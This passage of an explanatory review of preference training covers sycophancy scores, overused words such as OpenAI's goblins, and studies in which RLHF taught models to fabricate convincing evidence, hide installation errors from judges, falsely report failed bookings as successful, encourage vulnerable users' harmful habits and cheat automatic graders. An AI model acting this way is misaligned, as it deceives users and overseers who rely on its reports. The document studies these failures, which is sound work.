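A lower sycophancy score can also mean that a model has become more stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position endorsed by a user with how often they adopted one endorsed by a source described as reliable. Models that deferred less to users also tended to defer less to the reliable source. OpenAI did not report such a comparison with its sycophancy scores for GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement about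 when to agree.

OpenAI's later reports emphasize related harms more. In October 2025, OpenAI added a test set for emotional reliance. Its report on the August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes results for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally.

Tests of that update also gave conflicting results. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's self-harm policy, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses about self-harm, and OpenAI released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. This appears to conflict with its commitment of May 2025 to block releases over worrying proxy measurements even when A/B tests look good. But the 2026 experiments with real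 users measured bad responses directly, whereas those of April 2025 had mostly measured what users liked.

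## Favourite words: "delve" and "goblin"

Overused words are easier to study than flattery because a program can count them. Outside researchers tried to find out why ChatGPT wrote "delve" so often, but they couldn't settle the question without access to its training data. In 2026 OpenAI used its own records to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins, and got much further, although it didn't confirm the explanation by experiment.

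### Finding the overused words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. They selected the 50 words whose use had grown most between 2020 and 2024, excluding words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in PubMed, and ChatGPT used it 183 times per million.

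Most of the 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and preprint abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. ChatGPT therefore seems unlikely to have simply copied the frequencies in its training text, though OpenAI has not disclosed what that text was. The favourites also changed between models. GPT-4o mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as ChatGPT-3.5 but "underscores" 17 times as often. Juzek and Ward could not tell whether the difference arose because OpenAI had intervened, because labellers had started to avoid "delve", or because of their own method.

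### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's recent base models are not public, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama models, which come in base and post-trained versions. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they had both versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of those words were also more common in its output than in the real second halves. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 125 occurrences per million words and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51. Twenty-eight of the 32 words that other researchers had listed as typical of language models were among those that increased.

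The largest percentages are unreliable, because a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base model's 2.3 million words. "Radar" is also on the list, apparently because several of the abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model stayed on the subject.

The comparison is good evidence that post-training causes much of the overuse in Llama. It doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, because they know of no evidence that the other steps lead to overused words. But the two versions also differ in supervised fine-tuning, which could pass on a favourite word directly if the example answers contain it.

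### Do raters prefer these words?

If preference training makes models overuse words like "delve", raters should favour text that contains them. Juzek and Ward found no clear preference in their first experiment, which had 201 participants in India. Participants disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with ChatGPT. The researchers had also told ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

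For the second experiment, the researchers had the post-trained Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They removed any version containing one of the 21 notorious words, including "delve". They scored each remaining version by how many words typical of the post-trained model it contained, and chose 30 pairs in which the two versions had similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the others in Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire labellers in such regions. Nearly half failed checks of attention or reading speed.

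The remaining participants chose the version with more of the typical words 52.4% of the time. Even this slight preference could matter, because at OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 120.

However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test gives $p < 0.01$, but it treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from about 200 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero rather than from 50%, the rate expected by chance. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. Participants also chose the high-scoring version in only 46.6% of the pairs where it contained "nuanced", the word with the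 largest increase. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern after the experiment and say it needs more data.

### The labellers' English

The best-known explanation is the labellers' dialect. In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" came from workers in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a somewhat different vocabulary. Willison passed on Hern's suggestion in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. The experiment just described can't test the theory, because it had no participants from outside the regions in question for comparison.

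Juzek and Ward checked samples of English from around the world and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words, too few to measure a rare word well.

Chooi (2026) tried a more direct test in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*. Scale AI, a company that supplies labellers, closed its platform to workers in Nigeria in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 before that date and Llama 3.1 after it. Chooi measured how far each model's word pairs were from samples of Nigerian and American English, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

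| | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.691 | 0.706 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.695 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.692 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.709 | 0.722 |

Post-training moved Llama 2 further from both varieties of English, but 0.003 less far from the Nigerian sample than from the other. Chooi describes this as a move towards Nigerian English. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does. These differences could have other causes, since Meta changed much else between the two models and the two samples contain different kinds of text. Chooi also assumes that Nigerian workers labelled data for Llama 2, which Meta has not confirmed.

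The counts for "delve" are very small. It appeared about four times as often in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but that ratio is based on five occurrences. The post-trained Llama 2 used it 7 times, and Llama 3.1, which was supposedly trained without Nigerian labellers, used it 12 times. Chooi concludes that the counts are inconclusive.

Nigerian English also doesn't obviously explain the pattern in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that models overuse words for emphasis, importance and rigour in several languages. A model could carry a preference learned in English into other languages, so this finding doesn't refute the theory. But Juzek and Ward suggest a simpler explanation, that hurried labellers may treat certain words as a sign of quality wherever they live. For now, the claim about regional English is a guess with very little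 evidence.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company first measured after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. It did not find the increase alarming at the time, and it gives no absolute rates.

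The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others. This showed where the habit was strongest but not how it arose, because the prompt itself invites whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than most.

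The next step needed records that only OpenAI had. It took answers that its models had generated during reinforcement learning and compared the scores of those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. According to the covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy, this is roughly when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. OpenAI does not say how large the advantage was or how many rewards it checked. If it checked many, one might have favoured these words by chance, but it would be a striking coincidence if that was the reward for the personality in which "goblin" was concentrated.

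### How the habit reached other personalities

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt. Yet it found that use of the two words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it, but some other part of training could have encouraged mentions of creatures in both.

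The inference is plausible because the same weights produce the answers in both conditions. Suppose the probability $p$ that an answer mentions a goblin depends on two adjustable numbers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bN$$

where $N$ is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. A reward given only when $N = 1$ pushes $a$ and $b$ up equally, since raising either one makes goblins more likely in the rewarded answers. If training raises each by 1, goblins become about 7.4 times as common with the prompt and 2.7 times as common without it. The Nerdy reward never corrects the rise in $a$, because it never scores an answer written without the prompt. The KL penalty hardly corrects it either. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, making such answers 2.7 times as common adds only about 0.0001 nats. For the two conditions to rise in nearly the same proportion, as OpenAI observed, almost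 all the change would have to be in $a$.

How much of a habit ends up in the shared part varies. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used supervised fine-tuning to teach small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others. With a "playful mentor" training prompt, much closer in spirit to OpenAI's, the habit stayed mostly within that prompt, with a gap of 62 percentage points between it and the others.

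The team found that habits tend to spread more when the training prompt leaves the model's internal state close to its state without any system prompt. Earlier training can also change the result. When the team first trained the model to give its default answers under the mentor prompt, the gap for goblins fell only to 51 points, but the gap for sycophancy fell from 26 points to 6.

These results make OpenAI's account possible but not certain, since a prompt like Nerdy might have kept the habit from spreading. However, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and in the team's one experiment with that method the behaviour spread widely. A model trained on programming problems under one prompt learned to cheat the automatic grader in about 50% of answers, and it cheated in 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

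Zhao and colleagues also tried to stop a habit from spreading to other prompts by penalising, during training, any change in the model's answers under its default prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64%.

### Recycled answers and GPT-5.5

OpenAI suspects that the habit also spread through its training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If a reward has made mentions of goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to imitate the habit before its own reinforcement learning begins. If that model then serves as the reference model, the habit becomes part of the baseline, and the KL penalty discourages losing it.

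When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other favourite words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not report how many examples contained the favourite words or how much those examples affected the model.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature words became less frequent in GPT-5.4's answers. That drop is weak evidence of how the habit arose, because removing the setting also removed the answers in which most of the goblins appeared. GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because it never offered the Nerdy personality yet mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that setting. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

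OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins while testing it in Codex, the company's programming tool, so the company added an instruction never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. The instruction appears four times in the Codex source code, according to Exame's *OpenAI se mobiliza para conter interesse espontâneo do ChatGPT por goblins* (2026). Users found it before OpenAI publicly explained the habit, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

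The instruction suppressed the words in Codex but did not change the model's weights. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction and also saw more creature words. According to Exame, the increase was clearest when the model was not using its extended reasoning mode.

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. Either change might have been enough on its own, but OpenAI made both at once, so it is unclear which one mattered.

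OpenAI's records were far more useful than those Juzek and Ward had for "delve", because they included the score of each answer and the examples used for fine-tuning. But OpenAI could start looking for the cause only after people had noticed the word. Its audit compared answers with and without "goblin" because a researcher had happened to see a few uses of the word, five months before OpenAI published the cause.

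## Answers that convince human judges without being right

Finding a wrong answer that looks right requires someone who knows the right answer, and labellers often don't. A preference label records which answer looked better to a person with little time and limited information, so a policy can raise its score by becoming more accurate or merely by seeming so. Theory explains why training can reward seeming accurate and, in small examples, predicts when a policy will learn to do this. The best-known experiment with human judges found a large effect, but critics have since argued that much of it came from how the researchers set up the training.

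### Judges with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge work that two 7-billion-parameter models produced before and after RLHF, without telling them which version they were judging.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already established the right answer. The 35 judges, all native English speakers, could read the passage but had three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests,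 of which there were 34 on average.

The team trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' choices on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot study, judges usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the team gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest official tests.

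| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose each time, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the first reward, judges did worse than chance. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of judges made more errors after RLHF, although they spent at least as long on each answer.

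Approval therefore became weaker evidence that an answer was right. Suppose a model is right half the time and judges approve 70% of its right answers. An approved answer has a 63% chance of being right if judges also approve 41% of the wrong answers, and a 52% chance if they approve 65% of them.

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the judges' comments to find out what had changed. Before RLHF, the reading model already made up evidence, but some of it was irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

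Wrong programs from the initial model usually failed the judge's first test, but wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the judge's tests, which had played no part in training. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

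The team also tried a detector based on a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than chance. Developers who check a model by reading samples of its answers may also miss the problem, because the answers can mislead them just as they misled the judges.

### How much came from the setup

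Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. In the reading task, the reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. The policy was given only the beginning of the passage. When the critics used GPT-4o to check whether these excerpts contained enough information to answer the question, the result was no in about 88% of cases. This setup gives a model little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

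The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer base model and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose during RLHF from about 50% to over 70%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the text therefore explains most of the improvement.

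This is strong evidence against the claim that correctness stayed the same because RLHF tends to leave it unchanged. The evidence about persuasion is weaker, because the critics did not repeat the human judging, and a model can be right more often while its remaining errors become more convincing. The critics also did not rerun the programming task, where the faults they found were less serious. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code.

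The original team replied that it had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that many training pipelines shorten their inputs. But the paper doesn't mention or imply either choice. The experiment still shows that when a reward can't detect errors, training against it can make errors more convincing to real people. It gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how far this experiment shows models acting on that incentive.

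### When judges see only part of what happened

An assistant that runs commands on a computer may do most of its work out of the user's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches such an assistant when the labeller lacks information about what it did. Siththaranjan and colleagues had studied the reverse problem, in which the reward model lacks information about the labeller.

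Let $s$ be everything that happened, $o(s)$ the part that the judge saw, and $G(s)$ the true value of the outcome. The judge has to guess at the rest, so the outcome appears to be worth

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

where $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability that the judge gives to $s'$ after seeing $o(s)$. If judges otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the same events always look the same to them, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of $G$. DPO has the same problem.

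Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average apparent value. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates its results, counting zero when there is no overestimate, and $E^-(\pi)$ the same for underestimates. Then

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the judge overestimates this policy more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better and the judge overestimates it more, and overjustification when a policy has a lower true value and the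 judge underestimates it less. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

One of their examples shows deceptive inflation. An assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The attempt works half the time. The drivers alone are worth 1, success is worth 11, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a failure whose error message the assistant hides is worth −5. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried and that it hid a failure, so the judge values the result at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

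Another example shows overjustification. The assistant has installed Python, worth 1, and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. This also succeeds half the time, bringing the total to 6, and failure brings it to 0. The normal log shows only failures. A verbose log also shows success, but the user dislikes reading it, which lowers the total by 1. The judge believes that a log showing neither success nor failure means success only 10% of the time, so such a log appears to be worth 1.5.

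| Plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA: stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA: try, and log any error | **3.5** | 3.5 |
| CUDA: try, and hide any error | 3 | **4.5** |
| NumPy: stop after Python | 1 | 1.5 |
| NumPy: try with the normal log | **3** | 0.75 |
| NumPy: try with the verbose log | 2.5 | **2.5** |

RLHF selects the plan that looks best to the human judges, so the assistant hides errors in the CUDA example and writes the unwanted log in the NumPy example.

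A more suspicious judge doesn't always help. In the CUDA example, RLHF stops favoring hidden errors once the judge is more than 83% sure that silence conceals a failure, because a silent log then looks worse than a visible error. But if the installation works only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% suspicious, the best plan is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. RLHF instead selects an installation attempt that leaves any errors visible, worth −2.5 on average, because stopping also produces a silent log, which looks even worse to the judge. Trust causes problems too. If the judge in the NumPy example believes that silence means success 90% of the time, RLHF selects a plan that doesn't install NumPy at all.

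Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with many beliefs and penalties. As these varied, the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and it matched the prediction in all but four settings of the NumPy example. The theory could predict behaviour before training here only because the researchers had specified the judge's beliefs and the value of every outcome. For real labellers and long logs, a developer would have to estimate both.

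### Harm limited to a few users

Some judges are also easier to win over than others. A policy usually has no information about a hired labeller, so it can learn only what works on labellers in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to treat people differently according to what they reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Carroll is also one of the critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

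Language models played the users and rated each conversation. The team treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. It then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the process over several rounds. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot and rewarded it for encouraging them, and the model learned to encourage them. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

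Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging their harmful habits, so the team made only some of the users in the therapy setting do so. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The formula for the ideal policy helps to explain why so few users are enough. It applies to each prompt separately, regardless of how common the prompt is. If a prompt reveals that this user will reward a harmful answer, the ideal answer to it doesn't depend on what other users reward. Rarity can slow learning, because the model sees fewer examples, but it doesn't change the optimum. The formula is for the RLHF objective, not KTO, but any method that adapts answers to prompts can exploit the same difference between users.

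At first, the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Later experiments used less obvious signs and made half of the users susceptible. When the only sign was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them even faster. When the first messages were identical, the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

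Standard tests can easily miss such behaviour. If a model harms only 2% of users, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them. The test may also never include the sign that triggers the behaviour. On two of the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, it improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting.

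The experiment shows that targeting can arise, but it doesn't show how often, because the simulated users followed the researchers' instructions and the booking tool failed every time. The GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts are better evidence of how real users' feedback changes a model, but neither OpenAI nor Meta reported whether the effects were concentrated in particular users.

### Better-equipped judges

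These failures all depend on judges missing something, so an obvious response is to give judges more time, information or help. Another is to replace them with automatic checks where the task allows it.

Wen and colleagues tested checkable rewards by retraining their models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and wrong answers became slightly more convincing, but much less so than with the original rewards. For programming, they replaced two simple tests with the full set, and judges' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and judges more often said they were unsure. An automatic check therefore improves only what it covers, and it can be too weak, as the two-test reward was. A model can also learn to cheat its grader, as one did when Zhao and colleagues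 trained it on programming problems.

In the experiment by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose when the policy and the reward model were given the whole passage. This is the most encouraging of these results for ordinary RLHF because it didn't require better human judges. But giving the models more information can't help when the labels come from people who saw too little.

Longer evaluation requires many more hours of human work. At three minutes each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would take about 70,000 hours. At 15 minutes each, long enough to read one of the passages in the reading task, they would take about 350,000 hours. Lang and colleagues mention a less time-consuming option, combining a few well-informed judgements with many quick ones.

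They also tried correcting for what the judge could not see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong plan, a version given the judge's beliefs chose the right one in three, though one of those was by luck, according to the paper. It failed in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Suppose a judge who sees that log assigns probability $q$ to suppression. If we add $c$ to the value of success with suppression and subtract $cq/(1-q)$ from the value of success without it, the judge's comparisons stay the same. Even unlimited data therefore can't rule out a reward that favours hiding errors.

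Another language model can help a judge by criticising an answer, writing test cases or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle errors that could mislead the judge.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations that users had rated and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but less than the team expected. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter had access to the failed bookings and was instructed that hiding errors from users was deceptive. It stopped the model from learning to claim that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really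 wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter often let this through. A stronger model might catch more of it, but users can still give a thumbs-up to whatever the filter misses.

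## What the training changes inside a model, and what it leaves in place

The evidence so far comes mostly from models' answers. Researchers who have a model's weights can also compare the network before and after training to look for what changed its behaviour. They have traced this change in some detail for toxic language, but made much less progress with broader traits such as honesty. Two studies of larger training runs suggest that a model's good behaviour can depend on the setting in ways that ordinary tests miss.

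### Less toxic text from nearly unchanged weights

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model, write less toxic text. They made 24,576 preference pairs by having the model continue sentences from Wikipedia, once normally and once with a technique that steered it towards abusive text.

As GPT-2 processes a token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of its 24 layers adds to that list. Part of each addition comes from the layer's 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ adds

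$$m_i\,v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are lists of weights, and $g$ is a function that stays close to zero for most negative inputs. The weights $k_i$ determine what activates the neuron, and $v_i$ determines which words it then makes more likely.

To find the neurons that promote toxic words, the team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, using 561,808 comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. They then picked the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ pointed closest to the classifier's direction. Several of them clearly promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these vectors in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirms that such vectors can influence the text.

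DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 with little loss of fluency, but it hardly changed the weights. Their cosine similarity to the original weights was above 0.99 throughout the network, including for the vectors that promote toxic words. However, the neurons with those vectors became less active. After the word "Holy", training changed the most likely next word from a swear word to "cow", but the swear word was still the fourth most likely.

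Lee and colleagues attribute the drop in activity to many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most neurons are inactive at any moment, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, so it still adds a little to the residual stream. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and training moves each of their vectors by 0.001 in the same direction. Together, these small changes shift the residual stream by 0.5 in the opposite direction. In the trained model, such a shift moved the residual stream away from values that activate the toxic neurons. The ability to write abuse therefore remained in the weights, but the model used it less.

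The team conjectures that the KL penalty kept the changes small and widely spread. But the penalty applies to the model's probabilities, not its weights, so a large change in the weights would incur no penalty if it left the probabilities the same.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They ran each original model with its 256 most toxic neurons set to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Lower activations in the most toxic neurons therefore explain only a small part of the effect, especially in the last two models. Most of it came from slight shifts across all the neurons. Just over half of these shifts moved the model's state away from toxicity, and the rest moved it towards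 toxicity.

When the researchers copied only the shifts away from toxicity, they reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. That range is limited evidence because they had left out the neurons whose shifts increased toxicity. In a better test, they adjusted the original models' activations according to each neuron's direction, without DPO. At a suitable strength, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, though the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real ones slightly less well.

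### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured which parts of an answer post-training changes most. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from another model. At each position $k$ in the answer, they calculated

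$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

The chat models also began nearly all their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2's chat model began its answers to 96.1% of the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable". Llama-2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Post-training therefore mainly had to make the models start refusing, since the base models could already complete a refusal.

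The formula for the ideal policy partly predicts this pattern. Let $V(s)$ be the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all answers that begin with the text $s$. The ideal policy then chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(y_k \mid y_{<k}) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid y_{<k})\,\frac{V(y_{\le k})}{V(y_{<k})}$$

A token's probability changes only if the token affects the expected exponentiated reward. If all likely endings of a refusal get the same reward, the tokens after the opening don't affect that expectation, so the ideal policy continues exactly as the reference model would.

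But if the reward favours answers that start badly and then correct themselves, the ideal policy would differ from the reference model later in the answer too. Qi and colleagues explain why training may not produce this difference. People who write example answers don't start with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces bad openings, so it is never scored on how it continues them.

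*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a further explanation. The later tokens of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones, and a token that is already nearly certain provides little training signal. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its logit (the score the network converts into that probability) is $1-p$. This gradient is 0.95 for an opening token with a probability of 5%, but only 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 99%.

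Other training methods can spread the change more widely. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before deciding how to respond, and the divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. In *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. A high divergence shows that training changed the probabilities, but not that it improved the answers. The comparison by Qi and colleagues also covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of preference training and supervised fine-tuning.

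### Style features and honesty features

Single neurons are a poor way to explain broad traits because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as flattery or the start of a paragraph.

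In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used such features to decompose preference training. They froze two Gemma-2 chat models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and trained only an adapter that turns features up or down at one layer. They used preference pairs from UltraFeedback and the SimPO loss, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. A language model identified "alignment" features, related to ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features, related to things like lists, punctuation and formatting. The researchers then switched off the adapter's effect on each group and measured the preference loss.

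| | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Trained adapter, alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Trained adapter, style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| New adapter, trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

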